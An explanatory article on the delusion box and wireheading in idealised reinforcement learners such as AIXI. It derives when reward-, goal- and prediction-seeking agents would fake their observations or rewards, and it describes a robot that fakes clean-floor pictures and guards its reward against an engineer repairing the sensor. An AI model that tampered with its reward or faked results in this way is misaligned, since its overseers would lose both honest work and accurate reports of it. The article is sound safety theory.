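# Delusion boxes and wireheading in universal reinforcement learners

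## What is a universal reinforcement learner, and what is a delusion box?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A universal reinforcement learner is an idealised agent with unlimited computation and no particular knowledge of its surroundings at the start. It considers every computable description of the world until experience rules that description out, and it always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build such an agent, but theorists use it as a limiting case, as engineers use the ideal heat engine.

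A delusion box is an imaginary device that sits between such an agent and the world and rewrites what the agent observes, following the agent's instructions. Ring and Orseau (2011) introduced it in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* to work out what several idealised agents would do if they could choose their own observations. They argued that most of these agents, including the reward-seeker, would use the box. The argument depends on the exact definition of the agent, which can be written in three short equations.

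### The agent, the world and the history

At each time step the agent sends an action *a* from a finite set *A* to its environment, which sends back an observation *o* from a finite set *O*. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who founded the theory, gives the example of a humanoid robot whose observations are camera images and microphone signals and whose actions drive its motors and loudspeaker. The full sequence of actions and observations so far is the history, written *h*, and |*h*| is its length. The agent remembers the whole history and has no other information.

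The environment is a computer program *q* that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. It can be any program, including one in which an action at step 3 has its effect at step 3,000. Random environments need no separate treatment, because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

The agent does not know which program it faces. It has a prior, written ρ, which gives each program a number between 0 and 1: the agent's initial degree of belief that this program is the true environment. A program is consistent with a history if, given the actions in that history, it outputs exactly the observations in it. The weight of a history is the total weight of the programs consistent with it:

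$$\rho(h) = \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} \rho(q)$$

The agent learns by discarding every program whose output doesn't match what it observes. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. The probability of observing *o* after taking action *a*, written ρ(*o* | *ha*), is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that would output *o*.

Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers, and only two programs remain as candidates for its environment. Under both, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 0 under the first program, which has 80% of the remaining weight, and always gives 1 under the second, which has 20%. Pulling the right lever once would show the agent which program is true, but pulling the left lever would not, even a thousand times.

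### Three equations for the general agent

The agent also needs a utility function and a horizon function. The utility function *u* assigns every history a value between 0 and 1, which defines what the agent wants. The horizon function *w*(*t*, *k*) is the weight that the agent, deciding at time *t*, gives to utility at a later step *k*. The simplest horizon function gives weight 1 to every step up to a fixed distance ahead and 0 to all steps after that. Another halves the weight with each further step. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), which restates the theory in slightly different notation, requires the weights to add up to a finite number. Without such a limit, two endless futures could both have infinite value, and the agent would have no way to choose between them.

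Ring and Orseau put the parts together as follows, where $t_h = |h| + 1$ is the present step and *ha* is the history *h* with the action *a* added at the end:

$$a_{t_h} := \arg\max_{a \in A} \; v_{t_h}(ha) \qquad (1)$$

$$v_t(ha) := \sum_{o \in O} \rho(o \mid ha)\; v_t(hao) \qquad (2)$$

$$v_t(h) := w(t, |h|)\, u(h) + \max_{a \in A} v_t(ha) \qquad (3)$$

Under equation (1), the agent takes the action with the highest value after history *h*. Equation (2) defines the value of an action. The agent cannot know which observation will follow, so this value is the average value of the histories that the possible observations would produce, weighted by the probability of each observation. Equation (3) defines the value of a history as its utility, scaled by the horizon weight for that step, plus the value of the best action available from there. Equation (2) gives the value of that action, so the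 calculation alternates between the two equations out to the horizon. The subscript *t* stays fixed, so the agent evaluates every future step with the weights it holds now.

To apply the equations to the levers, let utility be the payoff. If only the next step counts, the left lever is worth 0.5 and the right lever 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the agent pulls left. If *n* steps count, pulling left every time is worth 0.5*n*. Trying the right lever first is worth 0.2*n* + 0.8 × 0.5(*n* − 1), since with probability 0.2 the agent collects 1 at every step, and with probability 0.8 it gets nothing on the first step and then switches to the left lever. This comes to 0.6*n* − 0.4, which exceeds 0.5*n* when *n* is greater than 4.

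So the agent explores, although its definition doesn't mention exploration. It does so only when the expected gain in later reward outweighs the reward it gives up by exploring. If the second program had held 5% of the weight instead of 20%, the agent would have needed a horizon of more than 19 steps before it pulled the right lever.

The three equations do not specify the utility function *u*. With a suitable utility and horizon function, they describe an agent that pursues a goal, correct predictions or knowledge.

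### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-known agent of this family. It combines a particular utility function with a particular prior. Each observation contains a reward *r* between 0 and 1 alongside other information, and the utility of a history is the latest reward in it. The prior gives each program the weight 2 to the minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Theorists write this prior as ξ, the Greek letter xi, which gives AIXI the last two letters of its name. Hutter traces the prior to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest.

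Written out in full instead of step by step, AIXI's choice at step *k* of a life that ends at step *m* is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1..o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

*U* is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q*. The sum on the far right adds the weights of all programs that would produce a given course of events, and the bracketed term is the total reward along that course. The alternating sums and maxima on the left are equations (2) and (3) expanded through the last step. Each sum averages over what the world might do, and each maximum picks the best action in reply.

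Hutter has called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, partly because no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Later work has made that claim look weaker, since much depends on the choice of prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent, but also discusses the "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly believes that departing from a particular course of behaviour will bring zero reward for ever. Such an agent may never depart from that course, and so never discover its mistake. "Universal" therefore means that the prior includes every computable world, not that the agent will find out everything about the world it is in.

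No computer can run AIXI. The sum covers infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually produce the required output and which will run for ever. Hutter's 2012 overview described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that some algorithm could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though without showing when it has settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proved that AIXI is not limit-computable by default. An agent that only has to come within a small margin of the best possible value is limit-computable. Programmers have built much cruder approximations. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules.

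Ring and Orseau study agents that nobody can run because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that guarantee helps in reasoning about the limits of computable agents. It also makes bad behaviour easier to explain. An ordinary learning program might behave badly because it has too little data or makes a planning error, but when a universal agent has learned its environment, the likely cause is what it maximises. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* argues that "future AI" is too vague to analyse rigorously, so safety researchers need a well-defined algorithm to stand in for it, even an intractable one.

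The model remains in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter and Orseau, treats universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions. Wyeth and Hutter note that Orseau's general agent had hinted at such a class without developing it rigorously.

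### Where the idea came from

AIXI receives its reward through the same channel as everything else it observes, and worries about such channels are older than the theory. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of their brains, and the rats neglected food to keep pressing it. Such experiments gave rise to the word "wireheading", which means obtaining reward by interfering with its measurement or delivery instead of doing what its designers meant to reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued on the SL4 mailing list, apparently in January 2005, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and would then not do what its users were trying to train it to do. The discussion site LessWrong (2013) records the remark on its page about the delusion box. Ring and Orseau presented the delusion box in one of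 two companion papers at the AGI-11 conference in August 2011; the other was *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the box a precise analogy to the rat experiment for reward-seeking agents, because the rat and the agent both act to raise their reward directly. Hibbard treats the box as a natural extension of the idea for agents without a reward signal, which have no exact counterpart to the wire.

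### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the world outside the agent into two parts: an inner environment, which is the real world, and the delusion box. The agent's action becomes a pair, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, in which $d_t$ is a program for the box and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action. One time step then runs like this:

1. The agent sends out the pair.
2. The inner environment receives only the ordinary action $a^e_t$, responds to it, and emits an observation $o^e_t$.
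3. The box runs the program $d_t$ on that observation.
4. The agent receives the result, $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$, and adds it to its history.

At the start, the box runs the identity function, which passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can then replace this function with any program from *O* to *O*, such as one that alters a single detail of the observation or one that always outputs the same constant.

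Suppose a cleaning robot has a camera pointed at the floor. Its observation consists of the camera's picture and a reward, which is higher the fewer stains the camera can see. On an ordinary step, the robot drives forward, the camera picks up three stains, and the robot receives that picture with a reward of 0.4. If the robot has a delusion box, it can send, along with the driving command, a short program that paints over any stain in the picture and sets the reward to 1. The inner environment still emits a picture with three stains and a reward of 0.4, but the robot receives a picture of a spotless floor and a reward of 1, even though the stains are still on the floor.

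Equation (3) computes utility from the history *h*, which contains the observations $o_t$ that came out of the box. The observations $o^e_t$ that went into the box enter the agent's calculation only as far as the agent can infer them. A utility function of this type therefore assigns the same utility to a clean floor and to a picture of one that produces the same observations, however intelligent the agent is.

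Ring and Orseau contrast the delusion box with a more familiar kind of shortcut. If designers try to make a robot explore by rewarding it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, it soon learns that driving in circles works best. The robot exploits a loophole in the reward rule, but its sensor readings are still accurate. The delusion box instead alters the agent's inputs and leaves the rule unchanged. Ring and Orseau use it to represent real possibilities, such as an agent reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. They justify it by arguing that any agent in the real world will probably have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own inputs.

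The model makes tampering easier and safer than it would be in reality. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read the program in the box, both for simplicity and to stress how much control the agent has over its immediate surroundings. The agent can also program the box and send an ordinary action in the same step, whereas a real robot that tampered with its camera would spend time doing so and might break something. The agent's own code is outside the environment, as AIXI's is, so nothing in the environment can change it.

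The equations need no change to accommodate the box. An inner environment with a box attached is just another computable environment, so the prior already gives it some weight. But the agent isn't told in advance that the box exists, or even that its actions have two parts. To the cleaning robot, an action is at first only a string of symbols. Some strings turn the wheels, and others change the picture in ways that no movement of the wheels would explain. As the robot tries these other strings, the programs that contain no box make wrong predictions and are eliminated.

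Ring and Orseau skip this learning process and assume that the agent has already explored, and that its estimate of the probability that a box exists, P(DB), is as high as their argument needs. Whether this holds depends on the agent's prior and horizon, because an agent with a dogmatic prior or a short horizon could spend its whole life beside a delusion box without trying it.

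## Why does a reward-maximising agent use the box, and how sure must it be that the box exists?

An agent that is certain it has a delusion box can collect the highest possible reward at every step by loading a program that always outputs a reward of 1. But a universal agent is never certain, because there is always a program without a box that would have produced the same history. Ring and Orseau's first result, Statement 1, therefore concerns an agent that assigns a probability, P(DB), to the box existing. They argue that a reinforcement-learning agent will use the box once this probability passes a threshold, which depends on how much reward the agent can earn without the box.

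The agent in Statement 1 is a slightly more general version of AIXI that can have any prior and weights every step equally up to a fixed horizon. Hibbard points out that the argument doesn't depend on how the agent calculates its probabilities.

### Two bounds and a threshold

Ring and Orseau compare the best plan that uses the box with the best plan that doesn't. The exact value of each plan depends on what the agent believes about worlds without a box, so they use a lower bound on the value of using the box and an upper bound on the value of not using it. Both bounds are simplest to express as average reward per step, where 1 is the best possible future and 0 is the worst.

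Suppose first that the agent tries to use the box. If the box exists, the agent receives 1 at every step. If it doesn't exist, the string of symbols that would have programmed it does something else, perhaps something harmful, but the reward cannot fall below 0. So

$$v_{\text{yes}} \;\ge\; P(DB)\cdot 1 + (1-P(DB))\cdot 0 \;=\; P(DB)$$

Now suppose that the agent leaves the box alone. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work in a world that has a box. In a world without one, honest work might pay better, but it cannot pay more than 1. So

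$$v_{\text{no}} \;\le\; P(DB)\cdot \bar r + (1-P(DB))\cdot 1 \;=\; 1 - P(DB)(1-\bar r)$$

The agent is sure to prefer the box when the floor is higher than the ceiling:

$$P(DB) > 1 - P(DB)(1-\bar r) \;\Longleftrightarrow\; P(DB)\,(2-\bar r) > 1 \;\Longleftrightarrow\; P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

A cleaning robot that averages a reward of 0.4 by honest cleaning uses the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/1.6, or 0.625. For an agent that earns nothing honestly, the threshold is one half.

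The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Most agents would switch to the box at a much lower P(DB), because the two bounds allow for the worst case, in which the agent believes that, if there is no box, honest work would earn the maximum reward and trying to use a box would earn nothing. A robot that averages 0.4 has little reason to expect a perfect score in worlds that differ only in lacking a box. If it expects 0.4 from honest work whether or not the box exists, it prefers the box as soon as P(DB) exceeds 0.4.

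Even that figure assumes that the robot must commit itself for good. If a failed attempt costs only one step's reward, the robot can try the box once and go back to cleaning if nothing happens. This is the problem of the two levers again, with honest work as the safe lever. With *n* steps left, one trial is worth P(DB)·*n* + (1 − P(DB))·r̄(*n* − 1), and honest work is worth r̄*n*. The trial is the better choice when

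$$P(DB) > \frac{\bar r}{n(1-\bar r) + \bar r}$$

With 100 steps left, the robot that averages 0.4 should try the box if it assigns even a 0.7% probability to the box existing. The table compares the guaranteed threshold with this more realistic one.

| Average honest reward r̄ | P(DB) above which the agent is certain to use the box | P(DB) above which one cheap trial pays, with 100 steps left |
|---|---|---|
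| 0 | 0.50 | any above 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

As r̄ approaches 1, the guaranteed threshold also approaches 1, because the box can add less reward. An agent that can earn exactly 1 at every step without the box gains nothing from using it, so equation (1) doesn't determine whether it will. Ring and Orseau break such ties by a fixed alphabetical order of the actions, so the agent's choice would depend on how its actions are named.

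Making full reward easy to earn is a poor safeguard when the agent has a long horizon. An agent that averages 0.99 reward per step and has 100 steps left needs a probability of about one half that the box exists before it tries it, but with 10,000 steps left it needs only about 1%. This is because the 0.01 it misses at each step adds up, while the reward it gives up to try the box stays the same.

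### How much of this is proved?

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard agrees that the arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. The algebra of Statement 1 is sound, but Ring and Orseau don't prove that P(DB) rises above the threshold. They also don't define exactly what "using the box" means in worlds that don't contain one, where the same string of symbols has some other meaning.

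If the agent knows that the box is there, a proof exists. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a lemma about agents that discount the future at a constant rate γ, so that a reward *k* steps ahead counts γ to the power *k* as much as one now. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a manipulating action is available in every state and always yields 1, and that no honest action yields more than some number $r_{\text{task}}$ below 1. An agent that manipulates for ever collects 1/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that acts honestly for just one step, and does as well as possible afterwards, collects at most $r_{\text{task}}$ + γ/(1 − γ). Subtracting gives

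$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

The result does not depend on the discount rate. The minimum loss from a single honest step is the same for patient and impatient agents, so making the agent short-sighted doesn't make it honest when manipulation increases its reward immediately.

Both arguments need reward to have a maximum and the device to be able to output it. If honest work in a world without a box could yield any amount of reward, $v_{\text{no}}$ would have no upper bound, and no probability short of certainty would guarantee that the agent chose the box. If tampering delivers only some reward *b* below 1, the same algebra gives a threshold of 1/(1 + *b* − r̄), which is below 1 only if *b* is greater than r̄. For an agent with r̄ = 0.5, a device that delivers 0.8 raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.77, and a device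 that delivers 0.5 or less gives the agent no reason to use it. Real tampering that damages the equipment, or that works only some of the time, would resemble such a device more than it resembles the delusion box.

The agent's ability to reason does not stop it from using the box. Ring and Orseau note in passing that this is true even of a Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, because using the box is an improvement by the machine's own measure.

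### Will the agent ever find the box?

The inequality takes P(DB) as given, but a result Orseau published in 2010, a year before the delusion box appeared, gives reason to doubt that exploration will always raise it far enough. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally, on average over time, in every computable world. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior does so, and the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

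As with the levers, AIXI explores only while it expects the information to lead to more reward, and Genewein and colleagues note that it naturally stops once it is certain enough about its environment. This isn't a fault in its planning, but its certainty may be misplaced. Leike and Hutter (2015) stress in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but not, in general, the value of actions it never tries.

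Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can keep an agent from using the box. Take any computable policy that never programs the box. The prior mixes an ordinary universal prior, which includes worlds with a delusion box, with a punishing world that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts until the agent departs from the policy, and then gives no reward ever again. While the agent follows the policy, both parts predict the same observations, so no experience can shift belief from one to the other. The proportions can be chosen freely. If the punishing world holds 91% of the agent's belief, the expected value of departing is at most about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent therefore leaves the box alone for as long as it expects more than 0.1 from following the policy.

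Nobody would choose that prior on purpose, but Lattimore and Hutter give a simpler example with no punishing world. An agent can go up, which always gives a reward of ½, or down, which gives 0. In a second world that looks identical at first, going down for long enough without a break unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. The unbroken run takes up a quarter of the total weight that the agent puts on the future, so in that world the plan is worth at least ¾, against ½ for going up. But an agent that plays well in the first world must eventually stop making such long runs without reward. If the reward of 1 becomes available only after that point, the agent never finds out that it is in the second world.

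The delusion box in Ring and Orseau's model is much easier to find than this prize, because the agent gets reward as soon as it programs the box. A robot that had to spend weeks dismantling its own reward sensor would be more like Lattimore and Hutter's agent, and might well never start.

An agent might also come to believe in the box without trying it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI that had no chance to tamper with its reward during training could still work out from general knowledge of computers and machine learning that tampering would succeed. For a universal agent, this means that observations of other things, such as how its sensors work, could raise P(DB). This requires a great deal of understanding, which universal agents have unless their prior keeps them from exploring.

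Another proposed repair for the failure to explore is Thompson sampling, in which the agent from time to time picks a possible world, with probability equal to its current belief in that world, and acts for a while as though it were real. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists this among the remedies for AIXI's failure to converge on optimal behaviour. Such an agent would sometimes act as though it had a box, and would then discover whether it does. Thompson sampling would therefore make a universal agent more likely to delude itself, as well as a more reliable learner.

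Statement 1 is best read as a conditional claim that a reward-seeking agent uses the box if it assigns a high enough probability to the box's existence. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites Ring and Orseau for the stronger claim that AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks, because it eventually degenerates into hijacking its reward. This claim omits the condition, so it goes further than the argument supports.

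### The agent still sees the world

A reward-seeker needs to falsify only its reward, because its utility depends on nothing else. The cleaning robot did not need to paint over its camera picture, since a program that left the picture alone and set the reward to 1 would have given it just as much reward.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalises this narrower form of delusion with a "delusion function" that acts only on rewards. In chess, for example, a judge gives an "inner reward" of 1 when the agent wins, −1 when it loses and 0 otherwise. The delusion function then determines what reward the agent receives. If the agent has altered its sensor to always report 1, it can lose every game and see the lost positions on the board, yet still receive the reward for winning.

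Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker's behaviour with human drug use, but point out that the agent keeps its ability to reason and its information about the world. It gives up only the reward that the inner environment sent. If nothing could ever interrupt its supply of 1s, the agent would score equally well if it blinded itself. But if something might interrupt the supply, such as an engineer coming to repair the sensor, an agent that can see the engineer is better placed to protect its reward than one that has replaced the camera picture with a constant. The program that alters only the reward then scores higher, and it leaves the agent able to plan but with no reason to clean the floor.

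### Is the agent only doing what it was built to do?

One could argue that the agent has done nothing wrong, since its designers told it to maximise reward and it did. Ring and Orseau agree that, from its own perspective, the agent is "just doing its job". The box is part of the agent's environment, so an agent that uses it is behaving as an optimal reinforcement learner should. It fails only at the task its designers had in mind, which its equations don't include.

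Africa and Ting make the distinction explicit by defining two rewards. The implemented reward depends on the agent's observations. The intended reward depends on the true state of the world, and the agent never observes it. The two can agree perfectly as long as the agent influences its observations only by changing the world, but when they differ, nothing in the agent's objective favours the intended reward.

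The objection is therefore correct about the agent, and the fault lies in using reward as a specification. This is different from a badly written rule, such as one that sets a robot driving in circles. Africa and Ting argue that better rules can cure faults of that kind, while wireheading calls for systems in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. A better rule does not protect against the delusion box, because the rule affects the threshold 1/(2 − r̄) only through r̄, the reward an honest agent can expect to earn. Suppose the designers improve the cleaning robot's rule so that it also counts stains under the furniture, and the robot's honest average drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The new rule is a better description of a clean floor, but it lowers the threshold from 0.625 to 0.56.

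Reward works as a specification when the agent cannot reach the mechanism that delivers it. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, reinforcement learning theory assumes that this mechanism sits outside the agent's environment, so the agent can earn more only by changing the world that the mechanism evaluates. In the same way, a trainer can use fish to train a bear cub, but an adult grizzly can take the fish from the trainer's hand. Hibbard reports that Dewey reached a similar conclusion in 2011 through a separate argument about reward-maximisers that alter their environments. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Orseau said that rewards "can easily be faked".

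*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* goes on to argue that tampering is the only rational choice for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. Whenever the agent was rewarded for pleasing its trainers, a high number also appeared in some memory location, so an agent that understands its own computer can explain all its past rewards by that number alone. Past rewards are equally consistent with the agent's goal being the number or the things that used to produce it, but the argument works only if the goal is the number. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker has that goal by definition, since equation (3) sets its utility to the reward in its history.

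## What do agents that seek goals, correct predictions or knowledge do with the box?

A reward-seeker uses the delusion box because its utility is a number it receives in its observations. Designers could try to avoid the problem by replacing the reward with a goal to reach, or by making the agent value an accurate picture of the world. Ring and Orseau examined three agents of this kind. All three choose their actions by equations (1) to (3) and differ from the reward-seeker only in the utility function *u* and, for two of them, the horizon function *w*. Ring and Orseau argue that the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker also use the box, and stop observing the real world when they do, whereas the knowledge-seeker has a reason not to use it.

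### The goal-seeking agent

The goal-seeking agent has a utility of 1 at the step on which it reaches its goal and 0 at every other step. The test for the goal, *g*, takes only the observations as its input:

$$u(h) = g(o_1, \dots, o_{|h|})$$

The agent can reach the goal at most once, so its lifetime utility is at most 1. To favour quick success, Ring and Orseau give it the horizon function $w(t,k) = 2^{t-k}$, which halves the value of the goal with each step of delay.

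Suppose the cleaning robot's goal is to receive pictures of a spotless kitchen, a spotless hall and a spotless bathroom, one after another. Getting these pictures by cleaning the rooms takes ten steps, but the robot can produce them with a delusion box in three.

Statement 2 compares these two routes. Let $o^+$ be the shortest string of observations that would satisfy *g* from the present history, and let ℓ be the number of steps that the agent needs to reach the goal without the box. ℓ is never smaller than the length of $o^+$, because an honest agent must also receive a string of observations that passes the test. If the box exists, using it reaches the goal after $|o^+|$ steps, so

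$$v_{\text{yes}} \ge P(DB)\cdot 2^{-|o^+|}, \qquad v_{\text{no}} \le 2^{-\ell}$$

and the agent is sure to use the box when

$$P(DB) > 2^{|o^+| - \ell}$$

For the robot, the threshold is 2 to the power 3 − 10, or 1/128, so it fakes the pictures once it gives the box a probability above about 0.8%. If the rooms were dirtier and took 20 steps to clean, the threshold would be 1/131,072. The goal-seeker's threshold halves with every extra step of honest work, so it needs less evidence to fake the result of a longer task, whereas the reward-seeker's guaranteed threshold never falls below one half.

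When the two lengths are equal, the threshold is 2⁰ = 1. No probability can exceed 1, so on this argument the agent has no reason to use the box. A possible defence, then, might be to require pictures of all ten steps of the work, since faking them would also take ten steps. But this fails if honest work can go wrong. A robot that expects to finish the ten steps with probability 0.6, and otherwise never to finish, values honest work at 0.6 × 2⁻¹⁰. It prefers the box if P(DB) exceeds 0.6.

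The threshold of 1/128 depends heavily on how steeply the agent discounts the future. If the value of the goal fell by only 1% per step, the same algebra would give a threshold of 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. But the robot can try the box and see after one step whether the box has produced the picture it asked for, so a trial risks one step and may save seven. Even for a robot that hardly discounts the future, a trial is worthwhile when P(DB) exceeds about 1/8.

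Ring and Orseau also assume that honest work takes ℓ steps whether or not the world contains a box, whereas Statement 1 allowed for honest work earning the maximum in worlds without one. If Statement 2 made the same allowance, it would have to allow for the robot reaching the goal honestly in three steps when there is no box, and the threshold would rise to 1/(2 − 1/128), just over one half. Statement 2 is therefore weaker than its tiny threshold suggests, but a goal-seeker still eventually uses a box it is nearly sure of, as long as the box offers a real shortcut.

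Unlike the reward-seeker, the goal-seeker has to replace the pictures, because its utility depends on them. While the box runs, the robot receives three pictures of clean rooms and no information about the room it is standing in. How much of each picture it has to replace depends on the goal. If the test concerned only a green light in the corner of the picture, the program could paint in the light and leave the rest unchanged. Ring and Orseau treat complete replacement as the general case.

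Once the goal-seeker has reached its goal, real or faked, every later step has a utility of 0. All its actions then have equal value, so the tie-breaking rule decides what it does next, including whether it stays blind to its real environment.

### The prediction-seeking agent

The prediction-seeking agent predicts its next observation at every step. Its utility is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Like the reward-seeker, it weights all steps equally up to a fixed horizon. It always predicts the observation that its prior ρ makes most probable given the history. With a universal prior, this is Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours short ones.

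One might expect this agent to study the world closely, because a better model gives better predictions. Whether it does depends on how many mistakes it has to make while it learns. Suppose that only two observations are possible at each step. The agent predicts the one with at least half of the remaining weight behind it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent discards every program that would have made it true, and so loses at least half of the remaining weight. After *n* errors, at most 2⁻ⁿ of the original weight is left. The agent never discards the true program *q*, so ρ(*q*) cannot be greater than 2⁻ⁿ, and therefore

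$$n \le -\log_2 \rho(q)$$

With more than two possible observations, a wrong prediction may eliminate less than half of the weight, and Ring and Orseau give the error count as approximate. Under AIXI's prior, a program of n bits has weight 2^-n, so the bound on errors is the length of the true program in bits. The agent can make about 1,000 errors in a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe.

The agent can learn that a delusion box exists after far fewer errors than it needs to identify the true program. Let $Q_B$ be the set of all programs that contain a delusion box, and let $q_b$ be the true one. Since $q_b$ is only one member of $Q_B$, ρ($Q_B$) is larger than ρ($q_b$), which lowers the bound on errors. If programs with a box hold 1/1,024 of the prior weight, the bound is ten errors.

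The error count applies to a set of programs, as it does to one, on steps when the agent has told the box to output a constant, such as a black picture. This isn't obvious, and Ring and Orseau do not spell it out. Every program in $Q_B$ then gives the same output, however much these programs differ about the world behind the box. The agent therefore discards none of them, and each error removes half of the total weight, all of it from other programs. An agent that did this from the start would make at most ten errors before it believed in the box.

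Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 3 that once programs with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent will program the box to output a predictable sequence. It can then send itself a black picture at every step and always predict correctly.

An agent that seeks correct predictions may gain very little from the box. In a deterministic world of 1,000 bits, an agent that doesn't use the box makes about 1,000 errors in total, so over a million steps the box raises its score from 99.9% to nearly 100%. Under Equation (1), the agent takes the action with the highest value however narrow the margin, so it uses the box anyway. The gain is much larger in a world with a fair coin, because without the box the agent keeps mispredicting half of the tosses forever.

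A prediction-seeking agent would prefer easily predicted observations even without the box. A robot of this kind would have a reason to point its camera at a blank wall, and the box is only a more reliable way to get the same result. But the preference depends on the agent's ignorance. Ring and Orseau define an optimal version of each agent, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment, but their optimal prediction-seeker still uses ρ to make its predictions. If it could also use that knowledge to predict, it would never make an error and would gain nothing from the box.

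A prediction-seeker must predict its whole observation, and any real part it lets through could cause errors, so it has to replace everything. Ring and Orseau remark that being blind to the real environment makes the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker more like human drug users than the reward-seeker is.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function

$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

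The weight ρ(*h*) shrinks whenever the history rules out a program, so the agent's utility rises as it eliminates possible worlds. (The utilities lie between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1, but adding 1 to all of them would not change any decision.) The agent's horizon function gives weight 1 to the time *m* steps ahead and 0 to every other time. The agent therefore always tries to know as much as possible *m* steps from now.

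Suppose the agent looks only one step ahead. After action *a* and observation *o*, the remaining weight is ρ(*h*) multiplied by the probability of *o*. Averaging over the possible observations gives an expected utility of

$$-\rho(h)\sum_{o \in O} \rho(o \mid ha)^2$$

If the agent is certain what it will observe, the sum of squares is 1. If two observations are equally likely, the sum is ½, and if four are, it is ¼. The agent takes the action with the smallest sum, which is the one whose result it can predict least well.

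The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5, so its sum is 1. The right lever gives 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, so its sum is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The knowledge-seeker pulls the right lever at once, even if it plans only one step ahead, while the reward-seeker had to plan more than four steps ahead before trying that lever was worthwhile. Orseau told Muehlhauser that for a knowledge-seeker "exploration is exploitation", so it faces no trade-off between the two.

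Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* develops the idea into a separate theory. Orseau places the knowledge-seeking agent halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and calls it completely autonomous because it needs no teacher to supply rewards. Orseau proves that, for a class of horizon functions, the agent eventually does as well by its own utility as an agent that knew the world from the start, whereas AIXI has no such guarantee.

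According to Statement 4, the optimal version of this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". If it loads a program that always outputs a black picture, it can watch for ever without eliminating any program in $Q_B$, because they are all consistent with a black picture. The remaining weight can then never fall below ρ($Q_B$). If the agent looks at the real world instead, it can also eliminate the programs in $Q_B$ that describe the wrong inner environment, and bring the weight down towards ρ($q_b$). With the numbers used for the prediction-seeker, the lowest weight this agent could approach is 2⁻¹⁰ with the constant program and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ without it. The knowledge-seeker therefore looks for observations that could prove it wrong, which the prediction-seeker avoids.

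Ring and Orseau give the argument only for output that carries no information about the inner environment, but the sum of squares extends it to partial tampering. Suppose the inner environment is about to return one of four equally likely pictures. If the box passes the picture through unchanged, the sum is ¼. If a program blacks out half of the picture, so that the four pictures look like two equally likely ones, the sum is ½. Merging two outcomes with probabilities *p* and *q* always raises the sum, because (*p* + *q*)² is greater than *p*² + *q*². A deterministic program can merge outcomes but cannot split them, so once the agent knows how the box works, no program gives it more knowledge at the next step than the identity function does.

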